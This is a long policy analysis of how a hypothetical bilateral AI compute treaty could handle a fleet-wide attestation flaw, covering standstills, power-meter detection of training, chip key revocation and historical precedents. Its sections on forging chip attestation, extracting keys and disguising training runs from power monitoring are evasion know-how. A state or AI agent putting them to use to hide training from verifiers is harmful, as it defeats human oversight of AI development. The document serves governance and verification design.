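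A neutral panel avoids giving either state the last word, but finding its members would be difficult. One academic told Baker and colleagues that perhaps a handful of groups in the United States do very good research on attacking hardware, and that they all know each other. The same academic estimated that the country has 100 to 200 hardware security researchers, counting graduate students. Another interviewee estimated that Europe has at least 200 serious ones. Many of these people have presumably worked for a chip maker or a government. The states should therefore name the panel and its substitutes when the agreement starts. The Iran deal instead left each side to pick a member during a dispute.

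The panel would do best with a question that it can answer by experiment. Both states' teams could watch it attack chips drawn at random from each state's racks. If the attack works on all of the first 20 chips from a state, then with 95% confidence it would work on at least 86% of that state's chips, which would largely settle whether the flaw is real. If it fails on all 20, up to 14% of the chips, or about 100,000 of 720,000, could still be vulnerable. To rule out 5,000 or more vulnerable chips with the same confidence, the panel would need to see the attack fail on about 430 chips in a row, which would take 17 days at two days per chip on 50 benches. The result would apply only to the attack that the panel tried, so State B could reasonably ask for a second round if somebody published a better attack.

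Automatic downgrade is the best starting rule for an AI agreement, provided that a notice has to meet some standard of evidence, such as a working attack on one chip that an independent laboratory has reproduced. It protects State B during the weeks when a secret run could finish, and State A cannot block it by staying away from the commission. A downgrade should have modest consequences. Restoring UN sanctions was such a drastic step that the parties to the Iran deal put off deciding for more than five years. If a downgrade only means that signatures need support from seals and power logs, State B can ask for one without starting a crisis, and State A loses little by accepting it.

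The weak point is that both states must agree to restore trust. A state that liked the extra inspections could keep them going forever by withholding its consent. The agreement could let the commission restore trust by consensus at any time, and let the panel do so if the commission has not decided within, say, 30 days of a repair. In that case, the panel would repeat its experiment on repaired chips.

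## Holding activity still while verification is degraded

An automatic downgrade changes how much weight State B gives to a signed report, but State A could still start a large training run the next day. A standstill, which is a temporary undertaking not to begin or expand specified activities, would prohibit that. It has to start with the short notice, before the commission or the panel has decided anything. General treaty law imposes no such duty, so the agreement has to include it.

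The invented agreement only requires the two states to declare large runs, so a freeze would temporarily turn it into a cap. A state that refused a cap in the negotiations will be suspicious of such a clause, which is a good reason to keep the list of frozen activities short and give the freeze a fixed end.

### What to freeze and how to check it

| Frozen activity | Check that needs no chip signature | What could still escape |
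|---|---|---|
| New large runs, and growth of existing ones | A list of running jobs from day 0, power meters, inspectors on site | Runs at hidden sites, or small enough to fall within the meters' error |
| Moves of chips between sites | Seals on racks, cameras at doors, counts | Chips that left before day 0 |
| Changes of software | Comparison of sampled storage drives with copies from day 0 | Changes inside the chip itself |
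| Deletion of logs | Copies or hashes lodged with a neutral body | Logs that nobody kept, or that somebody had already altered |

Without the list of running jobs, State A could start a small run and enlarge it later. Jobs on the list could continue at their listed size. Runs that began in the two weeks before the notice should probably count as new, since a state that knows a notice is coming could otherwise start one just before it.

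Power meters can also detect training by its rhythm. During training, chips alternate about once a second between computing, which draws a lot of power, and exchanging results, which draws less. Answering users' requests has no such steady rhythm. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) tests a method that follows this rhythm as it drifts. The method needs a meter outside the operator's control, such as a clamp on the input cable, that samples at least twice a second. Given five minutes of readings, it detected at least 96% of undisguised runs, with a 1% false alarm rate. At State A's 40 sites that would mean about 115 false alarms a day, so State B would do better to judge each site on a full day of readings. With a full day, the method caught at least 87% of runs even against the best disguise the researchers found, and 40 sites would produce about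 one false alarm every 25 days.

All these results come from simulated power traces. The method also reacts to any other work with a similar rhythm. The simulated run made up 90% of the AI load behind the meter, and a run on a few racks of a busy site would presumably be harder to detect.

Inspectors have to stop chips from leaving, because finding them afterwards is much harder. A site running 100 racks needs about 7 megawatts, less than satellites can reliably detect. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 10,000 to 30,000 data centres worldwide above 0.1 megawatts, and note that a small site can't be distinguished by its power use from a hospital or a cold-storage warehouse. The freeze also needs an exception for repairs. If 5% of chips fail in a year (an invented rate), State A replaces about 100 a day. The failed chips should go into a sealed cage on site.

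Software is the hardest thing to freeze because inspectors relied on attestation to see it. They could pull storage drives from randomly chosen machines and read them on their own computers, since State A controls what a running machine reports about itself, but this would not let them read the chip's internal software. A complete ban on software changes would block the repair, so the joint repair team should approve each update.

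Baker and colleagues estimate that storing usage data adds about 0.01% or less to the cost of processing it. But the data may include medical records or state secrets, and some AI companies promise certain customers that they will keep nothing. For normal times, Baker and colleagues suggest deleting such data after perhaps a few days, a routine that a standstill would have to override. Another of their ideas would limit the intrusion. State A supplies hashes of all its data, State B picks some at random, and State A stores only the items picked.

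Inspectors who are already in the buildings would make all four freezes easier to check. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* argues that inspectors who work beside staff, question them and examine the hardware could make it extremely difficult to conduct an unapproved run unnoticed. That is plausible for declared sites, but it does not help with undeclared ones.

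### Switching the chips off

Baker and colleagues' ladder includes a precautionary pause, which means shutting down some or all data centres when a violation is suspected. The pause would work equally well after a fleet-wide flaw, when there is no suspect. It would assure State B that no violation was under way on State A's declared chips, but not that there were none at hidden sites or during the previous 14 months.

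A pause is easier to check than a standstill. The 7 megawatts that 100 racks draw could fall within the meters' margin of error while the whole fleet is working, but would be obvious at a site that is supposed to be off. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) treats a pause as the last resort for states that do not trust chip monitoring. They power off or disconnect the chips and let a rival's inspectors confirm it, which also means losing the use of their existing AI models.

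Baker and colleagues expect a high economic cost but do not estimate it. In a separate calculation about data storage, they price an H100 at $2 an hour. At that rate, State A's 720,000 chips would rent for about $35 million a day, or $3.1 billion over 90 days. The businesses that depend on those chips could lose considerably more.

A rolling pause would cost about a tenth as much. If State A shut four of its 40 sites at a time for nine days each, inspectors could count, seal and meter the whole fleet in 90 days. This approach would give less assurance, because a secret run could continue at the 36 sites still working.

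Baker and colleagues also leave open who should pay for the losses. When both states' chips have the flaw, each can reasonably bear its own. When only State A's chips have it, charging State A for everything would punish it for reporting promptly, while charging State B would give State A little reason to repair the chips quickly. Splitting the losses equally for the first 30 days, then raising State A's share, would reduce both problems. A state that concealed the flaw should pay for everything. State A could also pass some of the cost to the chip's maker through its purchase contracts, which would encourage makers to test their designs more thoroughly, though few companies could pay billions of dollars to every customer at once.

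### What a gap permits

How long a standstill can safely last depends on how much secret work could go on in spite of it:

operations = number of chips × operations per second × seconds

The 100 racks above hold 7,200 chips. If each chip sustains 10^15 operations a second, which is slightly above the H100's rated speed but within reach of newer chips, they would do about 5.6 × 10^25 operations in 90 days (about 7.8 million seconds). Scher and colleagues estimate that training DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B took about 4 × 10^24 and 5 × 10^24 operations, so the racks could complete more than ten training runs of that size during the gap.

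| Threshold (operations) | Where it appears | Time for 100 racks to reach it | Chips that could run unseen for 90 days without reaching it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | Ban in the MIRI draft | 1.6 days | About 130 |
| 10^25 | EU AI Act, presumption of "systemic risk" | 16 days | About 1,300 |
| 10^26 | California's 2025 law on frontier AI | 161 days | About 12,900 |

The power meters may improve these figures for State B. In small-scale training, Kimpson and colleagues found that the most effective disguise raised the computation needed for the same result by 93% to 267%. If State A faced the same increase, its 100 racks would need 31 to 59 days to match an ordinary run of 10^25 operations.

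If the threshold is 10^26, 90 days is a sensible outer limit, because 100 hidden racks would get little more than halfway to it in that time. If the threshold is 10^25, State B should accept no more than about 30 days, and even that assumes the meters work roughly as they did in simulation. Thirty days is also enough for the neutral panel's larger test, which takes 17 days. A reasonable clause would therefore set a first term of 30 days and allow extension to 90 only where the threshold is high.

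With a threshold of 10^24, no practical time limit is short enough. State B would have to account for all but about 130 of State A's 720,000 chips, and power meters could not do that. An agreement with a threshold that low needs a full pause as its fallback.

Delaying the start of the freeze is harmful for the same reason. If the freeze began three days after the notice, once inspectors had finished sealing racks, 100 racks could already have done 1.9 × 10^24 operations. Separate gaps also add up, since a cheat can save an unfinished model and resume training it during the next failure. The same racks could have done about 2.6 × 10^26 operations in the 14 months before day 0, and a freeze cannot undo that work.

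Any fixed threshold also becomes less effective as algorithms improve. Barnett cites estimates that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. Over 90 days, that is a factor of about 1.3 to 2.7, so the commission should review the threshold at each extension.

### New START, 2020 to 2026

States have kept to limits for years after inspections stopped, most recently under New START. The treaty allowed the United States and Russia each to deploy 1,550 long-range nuclear warheads and 700 missiles and bombers, and to have 800 launchers and bombers in total, deployed or not. Outlook India's *Can Trump Bring China and Russia Together* (2026) reports that each could inspect the other up to 18 times a year.

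Inspections under New START stopped in 2020 because of the COVID-19 pandemic and, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Nukes Without Limits*, never restarted. In 2021 the two presidents extended the treaty for five years, the only extension it allowed. Russia refused to readmit American inspectors in August 2022, and Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation in February 2023. He said Russia would not return unless the United States ended its support for Ukraine and brought France and Britain into arms control talks.

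Russia stopped the treaty's exchanges of data, notifications and missile-test measurements. The United States responded by withholding its half-yearly data in March 2023, then stopping most notifications and revoking Russian inspectors' visas in June. Russia said it would still give advance notice of missile launches, according to *Гатилов: США усилили модернизацию ядерной триады* (Kommersant, 2026).

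After inspections had stopped, Russia said that it would respect New START's limits until the treaty expired. The United States made a similar pledge, according to a Russian foreign ministry statement carried by BusinessDay. In January 2025 the State Department judged "with high confidence" that Russia had not gone far above the limits, though it may have exceeded the warhead limit "by a small number" for parts of 2024 (quoted in the Arms Control Association's *New START on the Brink*). That judgement rested on satellites and other intelligence, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*. Without inspectors, Washington's estimates were less precise, but it could still tell whether Russia was far above the limits.

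In September 2025 Putin offered to keep New START's limits for another year, without verification. Donald Trump called this a good idea but never formally replied, and the treaty expired on 5 February 2026. Liang (2026), in *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty*, reports that negotiators in Abu Dhabi had discussed observing the limits informally for six months, which Moscow confirmed but Washington did not. Six days after the treaty expired, Russia's foreign minister said it would stay within the limits "only as long as the United States does not exceed" them. Thomas DiNanno, the American under secretary for arms control, told a conference in Geneva that a treaty with only one nuclear power was "simply inappropriate in 2026", RFE/RL reported. He added that the United States could deploy reserve warheads if the president ordered it. China declined to join any talks.

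Little has changed since. In July, Russia's envoy in Geneva blamed the expiry on Washington's wish to keep that reserve capacity (Sputnik, *New START Treaty Not Extended*, 2026). In late September, the Kremlin said talks should have begun "yesterday" (DeCamp, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'*, 2026). Putin joined Trump and Xi at the Shenzhen summit in November, with low expectations (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi and Putin end historic summit*, 2026). The three promised a dialogue on nuclear risks, but their declaration set no deadline or format (Hilotin, *'No winners in nuclear war'*, 2026).

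New START's limits probably survived the loss of inspections because breaking them is slow and visible. According to the Federation of American Scientists, bombers could take on extra weapons within days or weeks, but adding 400 to 500 warheads to American submarines would take many months, as each vessel returned to port. A secret AI training run could finish within days without being visible to satellites. New START suggests that two hostile governments can keep to agreed limits without inspectors, but only while each can detect large violations before they are complete.

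### SALT and the Iran interim deal

The United States and the Soviet Union had done something similar. Their 1972 Interim Agreement, part of SALT I, froze the number of missile launchers for five years. When it lapsed in 1977, both governments said they would keep to it while they negotiated its successor, SALT II. They signed SALT II in 1979, but the Soviet Union then invaded Afghanistan and the Senate never approved the treaty. Ronald Reagan had campaigned against SALT II, yet in 1982 he promised not to undercut it as long as the Soviets showed equal restraint. In 1985 he had an old missile submarine dismantled to make room for a new one under the limits.

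The arrangement ended in 1986. Reagan announced in May that the SALT limits would no longer bind the United States, citing Soviet violations that included the encoding of missile-test data. In November the United States exceeded one limit by fitting cruise missiles to another B-52 bomber. Restraint under SALT II had lasted about seven years because satellites could count launchers. It broke down when one side decided that the other was hiding too much, which is the position State B would be in from day 0.

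The 2013 interim agreement with Iran was much closer to a standstill clause. Iran agreed with six powers to stop enriching uranium above 5%, to dilute or convert its stock of uranium enriched to nearly 20%, and to install no more centrifuges. Inspectors gained daily access to the two main enrichment plants and could visit the workshops that made centrifuges. In return, Iran received some relief from sanctions, including $4.2 billion of its own frozen oil money, paid in instalments.

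Two of these terms would suit an AI agreement. The freeze came with more inspection, so it was easier to check than the activity it replaced. Payment in instalments also gave Iran a reason to keep complying each month, and instalments could spread the burden of a pause between State A and State B. The agreement with Iran took effect in January 2014 for six months, and the parties extended it repeatedly until the full nuclear deal replaced it in January 2016.

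### Objections to a standstill

A standstill may favour whoever is ahead. The 1972 freeze allowed the Soviet Union 1,618 land-based missiles and the United States 1,054. Washington accepted this partly because it led in other respects, such as warheads per missile, but Congress then insisted that the next treaty should not set lower limits for the United States than for the Soviet Union. In AI, the leading state would keep its better models during a freeze and could keep using them for research. Barnett warns that models able to automate AI research could bring rapid progress without new training runs. If State A were six months ahead on day 0, it might be further ahead by day 90.

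That advantage is real but limited by the time allowed. A state that expects to be behind can ask for compensation when the agreement is negotiated, such as the right to continue smaller runs with inspectors present. The leader worries instead that it will stop and its rival will not. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. A rival that cheated throughout a 90-day standstill could therefore close about half of that gap.

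Others will object that a temporary freeze may become permanent. The Iran agreement lasted four times its original term, and governments often find it easier to extend an agreement than to settle the dispute behind it. Some supporters of AI restraint would welcome a long freeze, and the MIRI draft envisages a halt that could last for decades, but a state that agreed only to report its training runs has not agreed to that. The standstill should therefore end automatically unless both states vote to extend it. As with the suspension clause, the drawback is that the layer may still be broken when the standstill ends, and State A may then resume large runs.

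The hardest objection is that nobody can check a standstill properly. If State B stops and State A secretly continues, the clause leaves the honest side worse off. At declared sites, meters, seals and inspectors would make secret runs slower and riskier, though most of the evidence on meters still comes from simulations. A standstill gives State B no protection against hidden sites, and if State A already has a large one, it gains from every day that State B holds still. State B's decision to accept a standstill therefore depends mainly on how confident it is that no such site exists. If its intelligence services cannot rule out a hidden site with several thousand chips, it should insist on a shorter freeze or on keeping its own listed runs going.

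## Revoking keys and replacing devices across a whole fleet

A standstill of 30 to 90 days is worthwhile only if the two states use it to repair the broken layer. For chips, that means fixing the flaw that lets signing keys leak, revoking the old keys, and giving every chip a new key that the other state has reason to trust. Nobody has done this under a treaty. Companies and governments have done it for web certificates and identity cards, in fleets of up to three million, and the work usually took longer than planned.

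### What a patch can fix

How far a repair can go depends on what failed. Gloria Z (2026), in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, goes through the known weaknesses of trusted execution environments (TEEs), the protected areas of a processor whose contents attestation reports describe. They fall roughly into four groups:

| Weakness | What an attacker gains | Repair |
|---|---|---|
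| The report leaves out something that matters, such as a start-up setting | A genuine signature on a misleading report | New software and new known-good values |
| Other software on the same machine can get at protected data | Data, and sometimes keys | Firmware update, then new keys |
| Someone with the machine in hand can get at its secrets | The chip's own key | Often none short of new hardware |
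| Someone copies or misuses the maker's keys | Certificates for chips that do not exist | New root key and new certificates for every chip |

Researchers have extracted attestation keys from commercial processors, so the loss of a chip's own key is a practical risk.

Intel and AMD, the main makers of server processors, offer a way to recover from flaws that an update can fix. Each chip leaves the factory with a secret S inside it. In simplified form, the chip calculates its attestation key from S and the version number v of its security firmware:

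key = f(S, v)

The function f is one-way, so nobody can calculate S from a key. When the maker fixes a flaw, it issues firmware with a higher version number. The chip then calculates a different key, the maker certifies it, and checkers can refuse reports from older versions. Gloria Z advises treating machines on the old version as insecure as soon as a patch exists.

This works if the thief has only the key for version 7, because that key doesn't help in finding the key for version 8. A thief who has S can calculate the key for every version, past and future, so changing the version number doesn't lock the thief out.

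When academics published attacks in 2025 that involved opening the machine, Intel and AMD replied that these products do not protect against physical attacks. But State A has physical possession of its own chips, and Gloria Z considers key extraction fairly easy in a treaty setting.

An agreement that relied on the makers' ordinary terms would therefore have no recovery plan for the attack it should most expect. The states would need their own contract with each maker, signed before they accept its chips. The contract should cover physical attacks and require the maker to keep issuing firmware for old models as long as any declared site uses them.

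### Why a leaked root key is worse

The closer a leak is to the maker's root key, at the top of the certificate chain, the more damage it does.

Suppose State A has extracted the keys of 5,000 of its own chips. It can forge reports from those chips but no others. State B has a serial number for each chip, so it can revoke the keys of those 5,000 if it learns which they are.

Now suppose State A has copied the maker's root key instead. It can certify as many invented chips as it likes, or give a real chip a second key. State B cannot publish a complete list of bad keys, because State A can always make another. The issuer's key often signs the list of withdrawn certificates too, in which case State A could publish a false list that restores keys State B thought it had cancelled. The only remedy is to stop trusting the root, which immediately invalidates the certificates of every legitimate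 chip under it, in both states and in every other country that bought from that maker.

Something similar happened in the Netherlands in 2011, when intruders broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch company that issued web certificates, and used its signing systems to produce more than 500 false ones. Somebody used a false Google certificate to spy on people in Iran. DigiNotar could not work out everything the intruders had signed, so browser makers stopped trusting the company altogether, even though the Dutch government used its certificates on many official websites. Microsoft delayed the change for Dutch users by about a week, at the government's request, to give officials time to switch. DigiNotar went bankrupt within a month of the news.

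An agreement can limit this kind of damage by keeping a list of good keys instead of a list of bad ones. When inspectors first register State A's 720,000 chips, they record each chip's public key, and afterwards State B's checkers accept only those keys. Someone who steals the root key then gains almost nothing, because a newly certified chip is not on the list. State A replaces roughly 100 chips a day, and an inspector should witness each replacement, so the list needs constant upkeep. It also does not protect against owners who extract keys from registered chips.

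### Re-enrolling every chip

In the invented example, the owner of any chip can extract its key, so the root key is sound but the device keys are not. Recovery might go like this:

1. On day 0, both states' checkers stop accepting the affected keys as sufficient proof. The chips continue to send reports.
2. The states and the maker list every affected chip by serial number and site.
3. The joint repair team prepares a patch, and both states examine it. The commission publishes the new known-good values.
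4. At each site, inspectors watch technicians install the patch, and each chip generates a new key internally.
5. The inspectors read the new public key from the chip and add it to the list of accepted keys. The same entry revokes the old key. (What reports signed before that date still prove is a separate question.)
6. They seal the rack. Once a whole site is finished, it returns to ordinary monitoring.
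7. Operators switch off any chip that no patch can repair, and inspectors seal it until a replacement arrives.

Suspending the old keys first and revoking them later has practical advantages. If State B revoked them all on day 0, State A would have an excuse to send no reports for months. Reports signed with old keys are weak evidence, but if State A is cheating, it has to keep inventing reports that fit the power logs and seals, and may make a mistake. Inspectors also need the old public keys to match each chip to its record.

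If the flaw may have exposed the secret S, the chip has to make its new key from fresh random numbers after the patch, so that the key does not depend on S.

Re-enrolling chips over the network would be much cheaper than sending inspectors. Each chip would generate a new key, sign the public half with its old key to prove its identity, and send it to State B. But if State A already holds the old key, it can do this on an ordinary computer. State B would then certify a key that belongs to no chip, and would trust it more than the old one because it dates from after the repair. An inspector therefore has to confirm at the machine that the new key came from that chip. The inspector would unplug the network cable and connect State B's own reader directly to the board, so that no other computer could answer in the chip's place.

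Estonia let most people renew their identity cards from home in 2017. That was sensible because a card's owner was the likely victim of a forgery and wanted a secure key, whereas the owner of a chip under an AI agreement is the likely forger.

Inspectors would also count the chips during the visits. If State A had moved 5,000 to a hidden site, inspectors would find them missing, and State A might claim that they had broken and been scrapped. At the hypothetical failure rate of 5% a year, about 42,000 chips would have genuinely failed in the 14 months of the flaw, so another 5,000 would be hard to notice. The agreement can prevent this by requiring operators to keep every dead chip or destroy it in front of a witness. That costs little, but the rule has to apply from the start.

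If a team of two inspectors can re-enrol a rack of 72 chips in half a day, which is a guess, State A's 10,000 racks would take 5,000 team-days, or 100 days for 50 teams. At $2 per chip-hour, the lost computing time would be worth about $17 million, compared with $3.1 billion for a 90-day pause of the whole fleet.

Inspectors are the scarce resource, and a slow patch makes the shortage worse. Estonia released its update 56 days after researchers warned it about the flaw. If a chip patch took as long, inspectors would have only 34 days of a 90-day standstill to cover the whole fleet, and the work would take about 150 teams.

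If a patch can't fix the flaw, the states need new hardware. Replacing 720,000 chips at an illustrative $30,000 each would cost $21.6 billion. The maker would first have to correct the design, manufacture the new chips and satisfy both states' experts. Cybernetica, an Estonian company that worked on the identity cards, estimated that physically replacing them would have taken at least a year, and they are far simpler than AI chips.

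A cheaper design would put the signing key in a small separate module, as NVIDIA does in its switch trays, so that technicians could replace only the module. State A's technicians could also replace it secretly, so the module would need a seal or an enclosure that both states trust.

### Five civilian recalls

The first three cases in the table concern web certificates, and the other two concern physical devices. A certificate is a signed statement that a certain key belongs to a certain website. Browsers rely on it to tell the real site from an impostor, and the company that issued it can revoke it.

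| Case | Fleet | Deadline | Done in time | Who was exempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heartbleed, 2014 | 107,712 exposed certificates on popular sites | None | Under 13% revoked after three weeks | Nobody formally; each owner decided |
| Let's Encrypt, 2020 | 3,048,289 certificates | Five days | 56% | The other 44%, by the issuer's own decision |
| DigiCert, 2024 | 83,267 certificates | 24 hours, then five days | None in 24 hours, all in about five days | One customer by court order, then everybody for five days |
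| Estonian identity cards, 2017–18 | About 800,000 cards | Suspension on 3 November, revocation on 1 April | 62% renewed, or 95% of cards in electronic use | Nobody, but about 35,000 essential users went first |
| Dutch voting machines, 2006 | 1,187 machines of one make | An election about three weeks away | All withdrawn | Machines of another make, until 2007 |

**Owners who were slow to act.** Heartbleed, a bug in the encryption software OpenSSL, most resembles day 0 in the invented example. Many websites use OpenSSL, and the bug let outsiders read parts of a server's memory, including its private key, without leaving a trace. It had existed for two years when it became public in April 2014, so every owner of a vulnerable server had to assume that someone had the key. Netcraft, an internet research firm, estimated that more than 500,000 certificates might have been compromised.

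*Analysis of SSL Certificate Reissues and Revocations in the Wake of Heartbleed*, by Zhang, Choffnes and colleagues, tracked the certificates of the million most popular web domains. Three weeks after Heartbleed was disclosed, owners had replaced 26.7% of the exposed certificates and revoked fewer than 13%. Of the old certificates that owners had replaced because of Heartbleed, 60% were still valid, so anyone who had stolen their keys could go on using them. In 4.1% of these replacements, the owner kept the same key, which left the new certificate exposed too.

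People caused most of the delay. Revocations dropped every weekend, even though 95% of the issuers' revocation lists were less than a day old. Owners who had passed stricter identity checks did little better, and Northeastern University reports that they had not revoked 88% of their exposed certificates weeks later. Some exposed certificates would have stayed valid until 2020 unless their owners revoked them.

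Publishing a revocation did not always help, either. Netcraft's *Certificate revocation* explains that Chrome by default did not check most certificates with their issuers, and relied instead on its own list of the most important revocations. This would matter less under an AI agreement, because only a few governments and the commission would run checkers, and they could all update on the same day. Slow owners would be a bigger problem than on the web, because a website owner wants to keep impostors out, while State A has nothing to gain from cancelling a key that it may be misusing. The new key and the cancellation of the old one should therefore go into the same entry.

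**Deadlines and exceptions.** In the next two cases, the issuer had made a mistake in the checks it carries out before issuing a certificate. No key had leaked, but industry rules still required the issuer to revoke every affected certificate.

Let's Encrypt, a non-profit that issues free certificates, found such a mistake on 29 February 2020. It affected 2.6% of its roughly 116 million active certificates, according to SecurityWeek (2020). The rules gave it until 03:00 UTC on 5 March to revoke them. It asked Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, for an exemption because the mistake was unlikely to have done harm (*Let's Encrypt*, a report by the user jaas on Mozilla's bug tracker). Mozilla replied that it grants no exceptions and that the issuer had to weigh the harm for itself.

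Let's Encrypt's *2020.02.29 CAA Rechecking Bug* (2020) told customers that revocation would begin seven hours before the deadline. But the organisation revoked only 1,711,396 certificates and left 1,336,893 in place, most of them still in use. It argued that seeing many error messages would teach people to switch off their browsers' revocation checks, which would leave them less safe. The remaining certificates had all expired or been revoked by 29 May, because Let's Encrypt certificates last only 90 days.

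In July 2024, DigiCert, a commercial certificate issuer, had 24 hours to revoke certificates affected by a mistake. It notified customers about 20 hours after it first reported the mistake, and counted the 24 hours from that notice (Rowley, 2024, *DigiCert*). Some customers thought the email was a fraud, and many could not replace their certificates in a day because they did it by hand. The mistake affected 6,807 customers, according to SANS, a security training company.

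One of them, Alegeus, which runs healthcare accounts, went to court the next morning and obtained a temporary restraining order that afternoon. *Health Industry Company Sues to Prevent Certificate Revocation* (2024) notes that the order covered only Alegeus's certificates. DigiCert nevertheless gave everyone until 3 August. It had first offered delays only to customers in exceptional circumstances, but so many claimed to qualify that its staff could not review the claims in time.

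CA/B Forum's *Dealing with Temporary Restraining Orders* (2025), a presentation to the body where issuers and browser makers set these rules, lays out the arguments. Alegeus claimed that revocation would cut millions of people off from their healthcare accounts, that the fault was DigiCert's, and that a week's delay would hurt nobody. On the other side, the industry rules require customers to accept that the issuer may revoke at once, but the court had not received all the contract documents. The presentation suggests requiring issuers to contest such orders and setting defined consequences for customers who seek them.

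The harm from delay was small in both cases because no one had stolen a key. After a fleet-wide flaw in attestation, a five-day delay would allow 7,200 chips to complete about 3 × 10^24 operations, three times the limit in the MIRI draft. But the pressure for exceptions would be at least as strong, since data centres also serve hospitals and banks. Once one operator gets an exception, others will claim one, and no commission could examine hundreds of claims in a week.

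**Suspending first.** Estonia handled its exceptions better. On 30 August 2017 researchers warned the state's Information System Authority (RIA) that an attacker could calculate the private key of an Estonian identity card from its public key. The flaw was in a chip made by the German company Infineon and affected about 800,000 cards, held by more than half of the population. Cybernetica estimates that the electricity to break one card costs about $1,000. At that price, breaking 5,000 chip keys would cost State A $5 million, which is trivial for a state.

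According to RIA's *Estonia resolves its ID-card crisis* (2017), the update came out on 25 October, and mass updating began on 31 October with several technical problems. Cybernetica adds that the distribution system could not handle so many cards at once. ERR News' *18,000 people unable to update their ID cards remotely* reports that holders of some older cards had to visit a police service point.

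Vaba Eesti Sõna, an Estonian newspaper in New York, reported that officials had said the law would oblige them to void all of the roughly 750,000 cards then affected if even one was confirmed cracked. The government did not wait for a confirmed case before suspending the certificates of 760,000 cards at midnight on 3 November. No flawed card was exempt, and none worked online until its owner renewed the certificates. That weekend, only about 35,000 people who needed the card for work, including doctors and court officials, could update, according to a government statement published by ID.ee (2017).

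By the end of March 2018 owners had renewed 494,000 cards, or 95% of those in electronic use, and the state revoked nearly 300,000 others on 1 April. Most of the unrenewed cards had not been used online for a year. RIA's *The majority of electronically used ID-cards were renewed* (2018) also reports that RIA knew of no case in which anyone had abused the flaw.

RIA's *Estonia Offers Recommendations in the Light of eID Vulnerability* (2018) credits the outcome partly to the option of suspending certificates, where other countries revoked theirs, and partly to luck in the card's design. The chip also supported elliptic-curve cryptography, which the flaw did not affect, so an update could switch the cards over. RIA had expected to learn of such a flaw from the manufacturer or through official channels, but neither informed it.

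A 95% rate like Estonia's would still not be enough for AI chips. If inspectors re-enrolled 95% of State A's 720,000 chips, the other 36,000 could perform 10^25 operations in just over three days. A chip without a valid key still computes at full speed, unlike an identity card, which is useless online without one. The final deadline therefore has to include switching off the remaining chips.

**Going back to paper.** In October 2006 a campaign group showed on Dutch television that it could tamper with the country's most common voting machine, made by Nedap. On 30 October, about three weeks before a general election, the government withdrew approval from 1,187 machines of another make, Sdu, after its intelligence service found that their radio emissions could reveal how people voted. Municipalities had to find substitutes, and Amsterdam voted on paper. The Nedap machines stayed in use for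 that election with extra checks and seals. In September 2007 an official commission recommended a return to paper ballots, and the government withdrew the machines' approval. In 2008 it decided against developing new ones.

The Netherlands didn't need a patch or a new key because it could fall back on paper ballots, which every polling clerk understood. The Dutch accepted that paper was slower to count. An AI agreement has no equally complete fallback.

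### Provisions for an agreement

**Who may revoke.** The chip's maker normally issues and revokes the keys, and its home government could press it to keep a broken key in force or to cancel a rival's sound ones. Gloria Z suggests spreading trust over several parties by involving more keys. One arrangement would give a signing key each to State A, State B and the commission's technical office:

- Adding a new chip key to the accepted list takes the signatures of both states.
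- Suspending keys takes one signature, backed by the evidence that an automatic downgrade requires.
- Revoking keys for good takes any two of the three signatures, so neither state can impose or block it alone.

Suspension must affect only the value of a chip's reports and must never stop the chip itself. Otherwise State B could shut down State A's data centres with one signature, and State A would be right to refuse the agreement.

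A court in State A could not prevent State B's checkers from rejecting a key, but it could order an operator to keep inspectors out. Each state should therefore write re-enrolment into its domestic law and be required to appear in court whenever an operator tries to block re-enrolment. DigiCert's terms already allowed it to revoke without notice, but a court still stopped it.

Each chip could leave the factory with a spare key, kept unused in separate storage and based on different mathematics. The flaws in widely used cryptography that Anthropic and OpenAI reported in December 2026 show why the mathematics should differ. If a software flaw exposed only the first key, the chip could prove its identity with the spare, and inspectors could re-enrol it remotely. If exploiting the flaw required physical access, State A might have taken both keys, and the visits would still be necessary.

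*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees Part III* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) proposes a stronger version for rival blocs that cannot agree on one trusted design. Each chip would work with two security processors, one from each bloc, and would lock down if their outputs did not match. A flaw in one processor would then leave the other working. The paper suggests this might raise the cost of the security features from, say, 5% of the chip's cost to 10%. The two processors would still need a protective enclosure that both blocs trust, and someone who got inside it might reach both processors.

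In the discussion under Rowley's report, a member of Google's Chrome team suggested something similar for websites. If a site had proved its identity by three separate methods, a flaw in one of them might not require revocation.

**Staged deadlines.** A single short deadline fails when most operators cannot meet it, as in the Let's Encrypt and DigiCert cases. A single long one would leave State B relying on forgeable reports. Separate deadlines would avoid both problems, and illustrative ones might be:

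| Time after the notice | What has to happen |
|---|---|
| 1 hour | Both states suspend the affected keys |
| 7 days | The states and the maker complete the list of affected chips |
| 30 days | The repair team delivers a patch, or reports that none is possible |
| 90 days | Inspectors have re-enrolled every chip that a patch can repair |
| 90 days | Operators switch off the rest, and inspectors seal them |
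| 18 months | Operators have replaced the sealed chips |

If a patch is ready on day 30, about 84 teams could finish State A's fleet by day 90. There should be no exemptions, but sites that run hospitals or power grids should get the earliest appointments, as Estonia's doctors did. Inspectors should finish one site before starting the next, so that each finished site is freed from the extra checks and State A has a reason to cooperate.

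The main risk to this timetable is a late patch, which would push back the last three dates, possibly past the end of the standstill. If the repair team cannot deliver the patch by day 30, the commission should decide then, rather than waiting until day 89, whether to extend the standstill or switch chips off in stages.

Once a year, each state could choose one of the other's sites for a drill. The checkers would suspend the keys of the site's 18,000 chips, and for a week only seals, meters and inspectors would be used to verify the site while it kept running. Then 50 teams would re-enrol its 250 racks in two and a half days. The lost computing time would be worth about $430,000.

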